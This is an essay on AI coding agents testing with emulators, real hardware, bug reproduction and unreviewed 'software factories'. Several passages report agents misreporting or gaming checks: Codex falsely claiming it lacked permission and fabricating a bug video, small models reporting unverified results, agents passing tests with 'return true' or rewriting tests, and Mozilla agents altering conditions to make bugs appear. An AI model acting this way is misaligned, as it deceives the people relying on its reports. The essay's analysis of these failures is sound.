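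But DeCarlo also noticed problems that no sensor measured. He had four similar bulbs, labelled with codes, and it was easy to pick up the wrong one. Some bulbs were dead. Windows sometimes reported a Wi-Fi connection that didn't exist. An agent with a complete log from the wrong bulb could spend hours trying to fix a fault that didn't exist.

Sometimes an agent can observe a problem but still needs a person to explain it. Anthropic gives an example from early trials of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to operate laboratory equipment. Claude was working with protein samples at the biotechnology company Genentech when some of them foamed and caused errors. Researchers had to help Claude see that the errors were physical failures, which no change to the software would fix. The standard lets people write down what they know about a device in advance, such as the weight of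 a robot arm, but they can only include a problem like foaming if they think of it beforehand.

### Emulators and their own tests

*Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) points out that whether firmware, the software built into a device, is correct depends on how it behaves when it runs. Emulators are therefore especially useful for testing firmware.

Eric Migicovsky, the head of the smartwatch company Pebble, left Claude Code running while he slept, in the mode that skips requests for permission. After six hours, it had gotten PebbleOS, the watch's operating system, to start up in a web browser. Migicovsky chose the task and the mode but reported giving no input during the run.

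Claude built on about 8,500 lines of code from Pebble's original emulator. In *pebble-qemu-wasm*, ericmigi describes how the project moved this code to a newer version of the emulation program QEMU and made the result run in a browser. *Project*, a file of working notes in the same repository, lists checks that an agent can make without a person, such as waiting for particular messages during start-up and taking screenshots. By 10 February 2026 the firmware started and the menus worked, but one watch face still didn't appear properly. The code covered six watch models, but only one had been tested at all.

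Visitors to the browser version soon reported other problems in the discussion of goranmoomin's post *Run Pebble OS in Browser via WASM*. One triggered an internal error just by pressing up and down, and several saw two frames a second or fewer. The emulator also holds every button press for at least a second, because it runs too slowly for the firmware to register shorter ones reliably, so it would be a poor place to test a quick double press. The successful start-up was progress on a difficult job, but it left most of the watch's behaviour unchecked.

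In *Firmware Emulators for Microscope Devices*, a programmer describes asking Claude for an emulator of a controller that moves a microscope's stage, the platform that holds the sample. Claude read the relevant part of the manual and wrote a program for an Arduino, a cheap circuit board, to answer commands as the controller does. It also wrote a test script without being asked, and the emulator passed every test.

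The programmer then tried the emulator with real microscope software and found two faults. The Arduino took about two seconds to start responding after the software opened a connection, and the stage reached every new position instantly, whatever its speed setting. One more prompt fixed the movement. To handle the delay, the programmer added a pause to the microscope software, changing code meant for the real controller to suit the emulator.

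The unrequested script is a small example of an agent making a test tool on its own initiative, but it didn't replace the programmer, who then tested the emulator by hand. It was also a weak check because Claude had written both the emulator and the script, apparently from the same manual, so a misreading could easily have appeared in both. And the programmer wanted a new driver partly because the real controller sometimes stopped responding at random. A manual is unlikely to describe such a fault, so an emulator based on one probably won't reproduce it.

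Testing on a real device can reveal behavior that the manual leaves out. In *The importance of pancakes*, a developer describes building an emulator of the RP2350, a small processor, with Claude's help. The developer first checked the emulator's main cores against QEMU, an existing emulator. QEMU gave the right results but not the right timing for each instruction, so the developer connected real chips and checked against those too. Several boards ran randomly generated tests over many nights. The finished emulator ran about 20 times slower than a real chip on one demanding program, but its instruction timing was based on tests of real chips, not just on the documentation and Claude's understanding of it.

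### A simulator that protects the equipment

The owner of an off-grid farmhouse in Victoria, Australia, built a substitute because they didn't want to give an AI model control of the household's electricity, which comes from solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. In *Controlling Hardware with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the owner describes using Claude Code to build a read-only dashboard that shows the state of the system. The same connection could in principle also start the generator or change the battery's settings.

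The owner instead collected data for a few weeks, built a simulator from it and let Claude send commands to the simulator. A chat message from anywhere in the world could then start the simulated generator. The owner writes "I wouldn't actually do that… probably" about doing the same on the real system.

Here a simulator replaces the equipment, and the person keeps control of the real system. Mistaken commands can ruin a simulated battery repeatedly, and the owner learns what the agent would have done without losing power in winter. The same tool can therefore let an agent work without a person on one project and give a person more control on another, depending on whether success in the simulator automatically gives the agent access to the real equipment.

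The simulator may be unreliable in the cases where a mistaken command matters most, because a few weeks of ordinary operation may not include the generator failing to start or someone overriding the battery's normal settings. The real system may also be poorly protected. The owner can control the battery from the house, and Claude Code runs on a device on the same home network. Leaving the start button off the dashboard doesn't stop an agent from sending the command some other way. Blocking such commands at the battery itself would be safer.

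### How small differences add up

The OASIS_OS project also uses a PSP emulator called PPSSPP. While adding support for JavaScript, the developer found three bugs that appeared only on the real console. One froze the console during start-up because the PSP's processor stops when a program tries to write a four-byte number to an address that isn't a multiple of four. PPSSPP lets the program continue.

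The project's automatic emulator test would pass a program frozen at its loading screen. AndrewAltimit explains that OASIS_OS is supposed to run until someone closes it, so the test counts reaching a time limit without a crash as success.

People can also misread results from real hardware. For three months the project's notes included a warning, "confirmed by testing", that a clock function crashed the PSP. The crash was real, but it came from a missing entry in a software library, and the function worked once the developer added the entry. Until then, the note had ruled out a useful approach.

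Even a good emulator becomes unreliable over a long run of changes. Let p be the chance that a change which passes in the emulator fails on the device. If the failures are independent, the chance that n such changes all work is

(1 − p)^n.

Suppose an agent makes 50 changes to the thermostat's software. Each passes in the emulator but has a 2% chance of failing on the real thermostat. The chance that every change works is 82% after ten changes, drops below half at the 35th, and is about 36% (0.98^50) after all 50. To be 95% sure that all 50 work, the owner would need an emulator that misses a fault in only about one change in a thousand.

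Real failures are often related, since an emulator that handles memory too leniently will miss every bug of that kind. If failures tend to occur together, the chance that all 50 changes work is higher than 36%. In the extreme case, where either all fail or none do, that chance is 98%. But a single false assumption can then ruin the whole night's work, and more tests in the same emulator won't reveal it.

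How often should the owner test on the real thermostat? The answer depends on how long a real test takes and how much work a hidden fault spoils. Suppose a real test takes c minutes, and a fault adds d minutes of rework for every later change made before somebody finds it. If the owner tests after every k changes, a fault will on average have (k − 1)/2 later changes built on top of it. The cost per change is then

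c/k + p · d · (k − 1)/2.

The first part falls as tests become rarer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when

k = √(2c / (p · d)).

With a ten-minute test, a 2% failure rate and ten minutes of rework for each later change, k is 10. Over 50 changes, the options compare as follows.

| When the owner tests on the device | Testing | Expected rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every change | 500 minutes | 0 minutes | 500 minutes |
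| After every tenth change | 50 minutes | 45 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Once, at the end | 10 minutes | 245 minutes | 255 minutes |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the time needed to find which change caused a fault. It also assumes that a failure does no lasting damage. If a bad version could burn out the heating, the owner should test far more often, or test first on a thermostat that isn't connected to anything. Still, like the earlier calculation of when an emulator is worth building, this one shows which quantities matter. If real tests are faster, the owner should run them more often. If a test took 90 seconds, as on the PSP, the best interval would be about one test every four changes.

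Each real test can also improve the emulator. When the microscope programmer saw the stage jump to its new position, one prompt was enough to correct it, and the emulator then differed from the real microscope in one fewer way. In *EmbedGym* (2026), a virtual environment where coding agents test firmware, people approve the hardware description at the start and check reference firmware on physical boards at the end. In between, the agent can press virtual buttons and change sensor readings without waiting for anyone.

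### Real boards without anyone at the bench

Agents can also work on the real device throughout. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents control of a bench of radio equipment, with instruments to measure signals and energy use, and enforced safety limits in code. Across six models and four tasks, access to the hardware raised the completion rate from 54% to 79%, and from 17% to 83% on the hardest task. But small models often reported results they hadn't verified. An independent check has to take its reading from the instruments, not from the agent's summary, which may be wrong even when the agent had access to the hardware.

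Linutronix, a company that works on Linux for embedded devices, runs a test laboratory in which agents use real circuit boards every day. *AI Agents Can Run Real Test Hardware Now* (Celep, 2026) describes how a developer can ask an agent to add a test. The agent reserves a board, writes the test, installs the software and reads the board's startup messages. If the test fails, the agent changes the code and tries again. If a bad installation leaves the board unable to start, the agent cuts the power and turns it back on.

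Remote control works even on a frozen board because the controls are outside it. A small separate computer, called a gateway, typically manages the board's power, its text console and the software it starts from. The PSP's command server, by contrast, stops when the PSP does, so that project needed a motor. Celep borrowed the arrangement from data centres, where servers have long had separate management computers for the same purpose.

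The laboratory also limits what the agent can reach. Each person, automatic test system or agent has to reserve a board before connecting to it, and the network blocks anyone without a reservation. Reservations and the digital certificates that identify each user expire automatically. The PSP's command server has no authentication, so anyone on the same network could replace its software. That may be tolerable for an old games console at home, but a shared laboratory needs better protection.

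Linutronix built the laboratory for people and automatic test systems before connecting an agent, and Celep chose to add one through a small adapter. The agent has the same rights as a human user and no more. Celep calls this "the whole safety story" and argues that it doesn't rely on the agent's good behaviour. (Linutronix sells help with building such laboratories, so Celep has an interest in the design.)

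The limits make it much harder for an agent to interfere with somebody else's board, but a developer can't tell from them whether a test was worth running, or whether the agent fixed a timing fault or merely made the test wait longer. The developer could find out from the code and the console's messages, but would have to decide to look, because testing no longer requires them to fetch a board or press a switch.

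## Reproducing bugs without the person who reported them

Before fixing a bug someone else reported, a programmer usually tries to reproduce it. For a phone app, this can mean installing the right version, signing in, setting up an account like the reporter's and repeating the reporter's steps. The programmer then has to watch the screen and judge whether any fault that appears is the one in the report.

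*Closing the Agent Loop* (Rajski, 2026) describes an attempt at the company Software Mansion to hand this whole job to an agent, Claude Code. The company had already built a toolkit called Argent that provided the necessary controls. Argent lets coding agents start an app in the iOS Simulator, which stands in for an iPhone on a computer, operate the app and inspect what happened (Kapuściak, *Meet Argent*, 2026).

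### One run on one bug

Rajski set the requirements for full autonomy in advance. The agent had to reproduce the bug with nobody stepping in, meet every condition in the bug report, sign in by itself, and find its way through the app where the report gave no directions. It also had to prove its conclusion, because otherwise Rajski would still have to review the whole session.

The bug was in Expensify, an app for claiming expenses. Users claiming for a journey enter its stops as a list of waypoints, and the list malfunctioned when a user dragged a waypoint to a new position. Rajski gave the agent a link to the public bug report, an email address and a long prompt. The prompt required it to list every requirement before using the app, including those that appeared only in the description, and to back each precondition with a screenshot, a log or something visible in the app. Agents in Rajski's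 earlier sessions had struggled to spot conditions that a report only implied.

Signing in would normally need a person, since Expensify emails each user a six-digit code. Rajski supplied a script that fetched the email and printed only the six digits. The agent therefore never read the inbox, where anyone could have sent it a message containing malicious instructions. (It did read the whole bug report, which also came from outside the company.)

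The agent signed in and looked for the right expense reports. It took a wrong turn, noticed and went back. It then dragged the waypoints, the step Rajski had worried about most because dragging needs more precision than tapping. When it dragged the second waypoint, all three lit up and none moved. When it dragged the third to the top, that waypoint ended up drawn over the second, with two street names in one row.

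In its report, the agent gave a clear yes as its verdict and matched each requirement to evidence, such as a screenshot showing two expenses in separate reports. It also included a warning from React, the software that draws the app's screens, that two items in the list shared a key. React uses keys to tell items apart, so a shared key could well explain why several waypoints lit up together. The agent presented this as the root cause, but nobody had yet tested it by giving the waypoints separate keys and repeating the drag.

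The agent made one attempt on one bug and succeeded. Rajski gives no count of other attempts, and concludes that an agent can be relied on to reproduce an issue on its own. One success is weak evidence for that, because an agent that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of succeeding on its first try.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Bug Reproduction for Android Apps via Pre-Assessment of Visual Effects* (Xiao, Huang and Wu, 2026) gives a better idea of the success rate, though for a different system. This system tries every available action on a screen, records what each one changes, and uses a language model to choose the next step based on those records. It reproduced about 88% of the bugs in 75 reports from 45 Android apps, and each success took about 20 minutes and 27 cents. The two earlier methods it was compared with reproduced about 59% and 13%. However, all the reports were complete,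 and real users often leave out details.

### A convincing video

Rajski didn't replay the run or look at the simulator, and treated the agent's report as "a standalone source of truth". The screenshots and the React warning are much better evidence than a simple yes, but the agent had collected them, and Rajski saw only what it chose to include.

This can go badly wrong. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that introduced a user interface bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video made in the normal test environment. Codex replied that it lacked permission, which Luu says was untrue, and offered a video from a browser under its own control.

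The video showed the feature working before the change and broken after it. Luu suspected a problem, tried both versions by hand, and found that the bug didn't behave as shown. Codex had set up an artificial environment that produced the expected failure. Luu calls this a fabrication. It isn't clear from Luu's account why Codex did it, but the video would have misled viewers regardless.

Luu still asks agents for videos because producing one somewhat reduces the number of false reports. Having other agents check the bug independently reduces it further. But a person exposed the false video by running the real program.

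### How to make a minimal reproduction

Running the real program is much easier when the steps are few. A programmer can get there by starting with anything that triggers the bug, such as a long file or a recorded series of taps, and cutting it down:

1. Remove one part.
2. Run the program again.
3. If the bug still appears, keep the smaller version. If it doesn't, put the part back.
4. Continue until no part can go without losing the bug.

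People get bored shrinking a failing input by hand and miss things, so programmers use tools called test-case reducers. In *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools*, Tratt builds one in a few lines of code and demonstrates it on a program that flags very long words. Given a dictionary as input, the reducer deletes one line at a time until only "antidisestablishmentarianism" is left. The reducer has no built-in rules about words or their length. After each deletion, it runs a separate check, called an interestingness test, to see whether the program still flags a word.

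Tratt also tried the reducer on a 78-line program that gave different results in two configurations. It cut the program to 54 lines in under ten seconds. Restarting from the top after every successful deletion removed three more lines but took almost ten times as long. The restarts helped because deleting one line can make another unnecessary.

The same method works on a person's actions. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes a crash in an early version of the Mozilla browser that followed 95 recorded actions. In 39 test runs over 25 minutes, the tool reduced these to three actions: pressing Alt+P, pressing the mouse button on Print, and releasing it. It needed fewer runs than there were actions because it could discard many actions at once. It also cut the web page involved from 896 lines to one.

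A reduction like this helps the programmer find the fault because everything left in it is there for a reason, as MacIver points out in *Notes on Test-Case Reduction* (2019). It also helps anyone who has to check an agent's work. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, Mozilla describes receiving more than a dozen security bugs that Anthropic's staff had found with Claude. Mozilla was used to AI-written reports that were plausible but wrong. Anthropic's reports included minimal test cases, so Mozilla's engineers could quickly reproduce each bug themselves, and they began making fixes within hours.

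Rajski asked for a report that nobody would need to replay. A short script that opened an expense with three waypoints and dragged one of them would have been a useful addition. Rajski could have run it in seconds to see the bug in the list, without trusting the agent's choice of screenshots, and run it again after a fix.

A single rerun can miss an intermittent bug. If a bug appears in only a third of runs, as in one of Tratt's examples, somebody who tries the script once will see nothing two times out of three and may wrongly dismiss the report. The chance of having missed such a bug falls below 5% only after eight clean runs. Reduction can also help, by removing whatever makes the bug intermittent. Tratt first accepts any version that fails at least once in several runs, and once the failures become more frequent, requires every run to fail.

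### When the smaller version shows a different bug

A reducer preserves only what its check tests for. Regehr, who helped develop the reducer C-Reduce, warns that it tends to give "what you asked for instead of what you really wanted".

Suppose the thermostat's display program crashes below zero with the error "cannot draw minus sign". The owner has a recording of four steps that cause it:

- load the calibration file
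- set the brightness to 5
- show 12°
- show −5°

The program has another fault. If it tries to show any temperature without a calibration file, it crashes with the error "no calibration". The owner has never seen this crash because the real thermostat always loads the file when it starts.

An agent now shortens the recording by trying to remove each step in turn. The table shows the results when the agent's check accepts any crash and when it accepts only the reported error.

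| Step the agent tries to remove | Check: did it crash? | Check: did it crash with "cannot draw minus sign"? |
|---|---|---|
| Load the calibration file | Crashes with "no calibration", so the step goes | Crashes with the wrong error, so the step stays |
| Set the brightness to 5 | Still crashes, so the step goes | Still gives the reported error, so the step goes |
| Show 12° | Still crashes, so the step goes | Still gives the reported error, so the step goes |
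| Show −5° | Nothing is left to crash, so the step stays | No crash, so the step stays |
| **What remains** | **Show −5°** | **Load the calibration file, show −5°** |

The looser check leaves one step, "show −5°", which crashes because the calibration file is missing and would also crash at 20°. It looks like a perfect reproduction of the owner's bug because it crashes and is shorter than the correct one. If the agent then changes the program to show a blank screen whenever there is no calibration, the reproduction passes, but the real thermostat still fails in the freezer.

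The stricter check prevents this. MacIver's tool requires the same type of error from the same line of code, and Regehr gives a check that searches a compiler's output for the exact error message. The owner can also catch the mistake afterwards by comparing the reduced version's error with the one in the original report, and by rerunning all four original steps after the fix.

Programmers call this kind of drift slippage. In *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, Holmes, Groce and Alipour planted pairs of faults in a small program and found that slightly over 8% of tests slipped in some way when reduced. In a large JavaScript engine, 3 of 113 tests slipped. Earlier work on that engine had found a rate of 23%, and Holmes and colleagues attribute the higher rate to a more aggressive reducer. Slippage sometimes reveals an unknown fault, so a slipped test may be worth keeping,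 as long as nobody files it under the original bug.

Agents can make a similar mistake without reducing anything. Mozilla later built its own system, in which agents look for security bugs in Firefox and must produce a working test case for each. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that this lets the system discard suspected bugs that it can't reproduce. Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 bugs that the system had found. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead reports fewer than 15 false positives in total. In most of them, an agent had changed a condition to make the bug appear, for example by switching on a setting meant only for testing, so the failure was real but happened in a browser set up unlike any user's.

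Mozilla couldn't simply forbid such changes. Automatic tests had no way to choose a colour in the colour picker, so one agent modified the picker to imitate a user choosing one, which exposed a real bug. Agents may also alter Firefox's code to imitate an attacker, but only the part that Mozilla already assumes the attacker controls. Somebody who understands the product has to decide which changes are allowed, and Grinstead's team updates the system's rules whenever a false positive gets through.

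### Oracles the agent did not write

Many programs fail by producing a wrong answer without raising an error, so the check can't look for an exact error. It needs an oracle, a source of the correct answer. Tratt's 78-line program failed this way, so the check had to include the correct output from the slower configuration. Requiring only that the two configurations give different answers would have let the reducer break both.

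In a project to emulate the CP-1610, the processor in Mattel's Intellivision games console, a person chose the processor code from an older emulator as the reference, and later tests compared the agent's work with it. That choice set the right answers in advance, so nobody had to work through the processor's behaviour by hand to judge each result.

With a reference emulator like this, a test can run the same instruction in both emulators from the same starting values and compare the results. If they differ, that instruction and its starting values are a minimal reproduction of the bug. A person can then look up the instruction in the processor's manual to see which emulator is wrong.

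As with the microscope emulator, if the agent wrote the expected answers itself, a single misreading of the manual could end up in both the program and its tests. Suppose the agent misunderstands 5 instructions in 100, and its tests repeat every misunderstanding. All 100 instructions would pass. Now suppose the expected answers come from the older emulator, which is wrong about 2 instructions in 100, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. On average, both would be wrong about only 0.1 instructions in 100, and the comparison would miss those errors only if both were wrong in the same way.

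Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five language models. Tests that the models wrote after faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, found that a model without the first agent's conversation or reasoning caught more of 46 planted faults than the first agent's own tests did. Using a model from a different company brought no further improvement. This suggests that reading the specification independently matters more than using a different company's model, at least for programs like the three they studied.

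An old emulator is more independent of the agent than a fresh conversation is, because people wrote and used it before the agent began. It isn't completely independent, since the agent may have seen its code during training, or both emulators may follow the same mistaken manual. If the older emulator has a bug, the comparison will pass a new emulator that copies the bug and fail one that is correct. The comparison also can't check anything the older emulator leaves out, as with the RP2350 emulator, whose developer needed real chips to check the timing. A person who owns an Intellivision could settle such doubts by running the disputed instruction on the console.

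A well-tested reference is often easy to find, because many agents are asked to rebuild something that already exists. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, with the established compiler GCC as their oracle. A trusted compiler can also narrow down a fault, much as a reducer does. A programmer can build most of a large program with GCC and only a few files with the new compiler. If the result breaks, the new compiler mishandled those files.

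### A useful tool for a different question

The person running an agent can also drift from the original bug. In a forum post, a programmer describes asking Claude Code to find every place in more than a million lines of code where data left over from one request to a web service could affect the next. Their team was considering a change to how the service handled requests, and the programmer had already spent four hours doing the search by hand.

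Claude Code failed at first. As the programmer kept going, Claude Code wrote about 4,000 lines of code that mapped the dependencies between parts of the service and stored them in a database. The code relied on an existing tool for much of the analysis. The programmer doesn't mention asking for such a system, but mapping the dependencies was a sensible early step in the task, which is enough to explain why Claude built it.

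To the programmer's surprise, the system worked. They spent two days exploring the database, found real bugs they hadn't known about, and filed a ticket for each. Then they noticed that these weren't the kind of bug they were looking for, and the team already had more bugs on its list than it could ever fix. In effect, they had been accepting any bug, just as the loose check on the thermostat accepted any crash. This mistake was harder to notice because each new ticket felt like progress.

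The programmer could have checked early on whether the database was helping, because they had written tests for seven real cases of the problem during the original four hours. If the database didn't lead to any of those seven, they could have put it aside.

The tests were supposed to run the same requests twice, with and without leftover data, and compare the results. Most unrelated bugs would appear in both runs, so they wouldn't count. Claude got stuck trying to imitate a web request inside the service's framework. Once it had a working template to copy, it wrote failing tests for five of the seven known cases and exposed one of four others that the programmer had suspected but never managed to demonstrate. It still needed prompting to continue when it declared the job finished too early.

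## StrongDM: cloned services and no human code review

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can use which of a company's systems. In July 2025 it started a three-person AI team with rules that people must not write or review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's chief technology officer and one of the three, traces the rules to a charter that the team wrote in its first hour, which included the words "hands off". The team therefore chose to take itself out of the loop, and nothing in the account suggests that an agent proposed the idea.

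The team calls its system a software factory. People describe the software they want, and agents write, run and revise it until it passes the team's checks. According to StrongDM's *Factory*, people still specify what the software is for and correct the system as a whole. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units AI companies charge by. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting if it costs that much.

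### From a specification to a score

The work starts with a specification, which can be anything from a few sentences to an existing program, according to StrongDM's *The Principles*. The team published a specification for Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory, without any code. In the Hacker News discussion *Building Attractor*, a reader who had Claude build a working agent from it said the specification was 6,000 to 7,000 lines long.

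At first, the factory's agents wrote code and ran it against ordinary tests. They soon found that they could pass a narrow test with "return true", which makes a function report success whatever happens. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code, because the tests were stored with the code.

The team therefore began writing scenarios, each of which describes a user's task from start to finish. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a shared folder, get it, and open a file. The team often stores the scenarios outside the code so that the agents writing the software can't read or change them. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

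Passing or failing was too crude a result for these scenarios, since much of the team's software contains AI models and may behave differently each time. A language model instead judges whether each run would probably satisfy the user. The team calls the overall result "satisfaction":

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the agents run 100 scenarios ten times each and ten of the 1,000 runs fail, so satisfaction is 99%. The failures could be occasional glitches spread across ten scenarios, or they could all come from the scenario in which a dismissed employee loses access, which would mean the product never removes that access. A team that makes security software would need to check each scenario separately and require some to pass every time. McCarthy doesn't mention such a requirement or say what score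 the team considers good enough.

The judge also makes mistakes. If a share s of runs are really good, and the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the bad runs and wrongly rejects a share b of the good ones, the measured score is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

Suppose 80% of runs are good, and the judge accepts half of the bad runs and rejects 2% of the good ones. The score would then be about 88%, or about eight points too high. Running 10,000 scenarios would reduce the random error to less than a percentage point, but it wouldn't correct the error the judge introduces.

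McCarthy likens the scenarios to a holdout set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to test a model on something new. In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a holdout as a promise that the evidence used for the final evaluation didn't help shape what it evaluates. StrongDM's loop runs until the hidden scenarios pass, which makes that promise hard to keep. An agent that never sees a scenario still benefits from its result, because it gets another try after a failure.

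For example, suppose a faulty version of a program has a 5% chance of passing all the scenarios by luck. If the agents produce 40 faulty versions that pass or fail independently, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. The team could guard against this by writing some new scenarios before each release and using them only once.

### Copies of Slack and Okta

The team's product manages permissions across services that other companies run, so a realistic scenario needs those services. The team had agents build emulators of six of them: Okta (employee logins), Slack (chat), Jira (task tracking), and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. It calls these emulators "digital twins".

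As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent all the public documentation for a service's API, the set of requests that other programs can send it and the responses they get. The agent then wrote a program that answered the same requests, and later added a simple user interface. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, said the team also targeted popular client libraries, which are ready-made code that programmers use to connect to a service. He wanted every library to work with the copy exactly as it does with the original.

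StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes several advantages of testing against cloned services. The agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour, whereas a real service would limit their requests, charge for them or block them as abuse. They can repeat a test under identical conditions, which makes a fault easier to trace. They can also test dangerous failures. For example, an agent could make the copy of Okta stop halfway through removing a user without locking out a real employee.

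The team had these copies working within three months. When Willison visited in October 2025, the team showed him the copies and a swarm of simulated testers running through scenarios. A screenshot from that November shows simulated employees introducing themselves in the copy of Slack, shortly before they need access to other simulated systems. Agents made the copies cheap enough to build. McCarthy writes that engineers had long wanted replicas like these but never proposed them, because they knew their managers would refuse to pay.

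### Who checks the copies?

StrongDM compares each copy with the live service until "we stop finding behavioral differences". It doesn't say whether a person or an agent makes the comparison, or how often anyone repeats it.

The copy may still give wrong answers after testing finds no more differences from the real service. If n randomly chosen requests get the same answer from both, we can be 95% confident only that the copy differs on fewer than about 3 in n requests. After 3,000 matching answers, the copy could still be wrong on up to 1 in 1,000 requests, which is 50 wrong answers an hour if the agents' scenarios send it 50,000 requests an hour. This estimate assumes that the comparison used the same mix of requests as the scenarios.

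The comparison also has to run at the real service's speed and within the limits that the copy avoids. Nobody can safely cause a dangerous failure at Okta to check how the copy behaves in one. The copies are therefore hardest to check in the situations where they offer something that the real service can't.

Client libraries help because people outside StrongDM wrote them, so the libraries are unlikely to repeat an agent's misreading of the documentation. But a library mostly needs a reply in the right form, so it will accept "user removed" from a copy that has left the user's access in place.

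Real services also change. If Slack altered one of its answers, the copy would keep giving the old one, every scenario would still pass, and the product could fail for customers. The team could catch many such changes by sending a fixed set of requests to both versions every night and flagging any differences in the answers.

A misunderstanding is harder to catch when it shapes both the copy and the product, as with the microscope emulator and its test script. Suppose a service's documentation states that deactivating an account "ends access". The agent building the copy and the agent writing the product both take this to mean that the user is logged out immediately, but the real service leaves the user logged in for another hour. A scenario in which an employee is dismissed would pass because the copy ends their access at once, although at a real company they would still have an hour to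 download files.

One run against the real service would reveal this fault, if it checked whether the employee was still logged in. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) identifies the same weakness in letting one AI model both write and evaluate the code. StrongDM's comparison with the live service partly addresses this, because a model's misreading can't change how the live service behaves. But somebody still has to think of checking the login. Someone who has administered Okta for years would be good at suggesting such checks, and wouldn't need to read any code to do it.

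### OpenAI's million lines

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI made human review optional. In five months, Codex wrote about a million lines, including tests and documentation, in roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes). The project started with three engineers and grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that it took a tenth as long as writing by hand would have.

These figures show why the team stopped requiring review. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day at about 670 lines each, or over 2,300 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need nearly six hours to read one engineer's code for the day, and longer if they also read the code that Codex later replaced.

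OpenAI's team gives each change its own running copy of the product, with its own logs and performance measurements, to spare its human testers. An engineer can then ask for the application to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether it does. StrongDM had to copy other companies' services, but OpenAI's team mostly needed to make its own product easier for an agent to examine.

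The team also moved its knowledge into files that Codex could read, because an agent can't follow a decision that people made in a chat. One long instruction manual failed because it went out of date and took up space that Codex needed for the task. The team now uses a guide of about 100 lines that refers to more detailed documents. Automatic checks enforce the rules about how parts of the program may depend on each other, and their error messages include instructions for fixing a violation.

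Agents review each change, and Codex revises it until they all approve it. Codex itself often merges the change into the product. If a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo admits that this would be irresponsible on a slower project but argues that here "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for a test version used mainly inside OpenAI, but it would be much less so for StrongDM's product, because nobody can undo a leak of confidential files.

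People at OpenAI still choose the priorities, turn users' feedback into requirements and check the results. When Codex gets stuck, they work out what tool or information it lacks and have Codex add it. Hundreds of their colleagues also use the product and can run into faults that no automatic check covers.

For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, but they couldn't keep up as output grew. They wrote their preferences down as rules, and agents now regularly search for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in less than a minute. Lopopolo doesn't know whether a program built this way will stay coherent over several years.

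### Should anyone read the code?

Morris, writing on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, recommends that people work "on the loop". If an agent writes bad code, a person "in the loop" corrects the code, while a person on the loop changes the instructions and checks so that the agent does better next time. OpenAI's engineers work this way. But a person can improve the checks only after learning that something is wrong, and a fault that doesn't affect the score may go unnoticed for months.

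In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Zechner (2026) argues that slow human work limits the damage from mistakes. A person can add only so many mistakes to a program in a day, and usually stops to clean up when they become painful. Agents can add thousands of lines in hours, and people who have left the loop don't feel the pain until a new feature won't fit or an update deletes users' data. By then they can't trust the tests either, since agents wrote those too. Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, advises people who use agents to generate only as much code a day as they can review, and to write the overall design by hand.

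Some simple arithmetic helps to show what this disagreement is about. Suppose a team adds a new faults a day, and each day it finds and fixes a fraction f of the faults already there. The number of faults eventually settles at

a / f.

If a program gains five faults a day and 10% of its existing faults are fixed daily, it settles at 50 faults. If agents write five times as much code of the same quality, it settles at 250. Better checks that raise the share fixed each day to half would bring it back to 50. Zechner wants to keep the number of new faults a day low. StrongDM is trying to raise the share fixed by running thousands of scenarios an hour.

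McCarthy replies that the worry about accumulating mistakes applies to older models. He writes that long runs of agent work began to "compound correctness rather than error" with a version of Claude released in October 2024. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that companies don't trust human programmers' code either, which is why they have tests, reviews and monitoring. The commenter would judge the system as a whole by whether it removes more bugs than it adds, and thought that agents had recently begun to remove slightly more.

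This reply is convincing for faults that make a scenario fail. But no scenario can reveal faults such as duplicated code or a confusing design, because the program may work perfectly until somebody needs to change it. For these faults, f is zero and their number keeps growing. After 30 days, the slower team in the example would have 150 of them and the faster team 750.

Another exchange in the discussion bears on whether a team could just write more checks. An agent had searched an entire table to delete one entry, although the program already had a much faster way to do it. One commenter suggested setting a time limit for the operation and letting the agent work until it met the limit, with no need to read the code. The objection was that two operations can each be fast enough alone and still slow each other down when a user runs one straight after the other, and nobody can specify every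 such combination in advance.

Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, finds that unattended loops work very well for some jobs. He has used one to translate a program into another programming language, where the original shows what the new version should do. Loops also suit experiments and security scans, which don't leave behind code to maintain. He has had little success with code that needs to last. If a program sometimes saves damaged data, for instance, an agent tends to add code that tolerates the damage instead of preventing it. In a loop, each such addition can make a failing check pass, so the score improves as the program becomes harder to understand.

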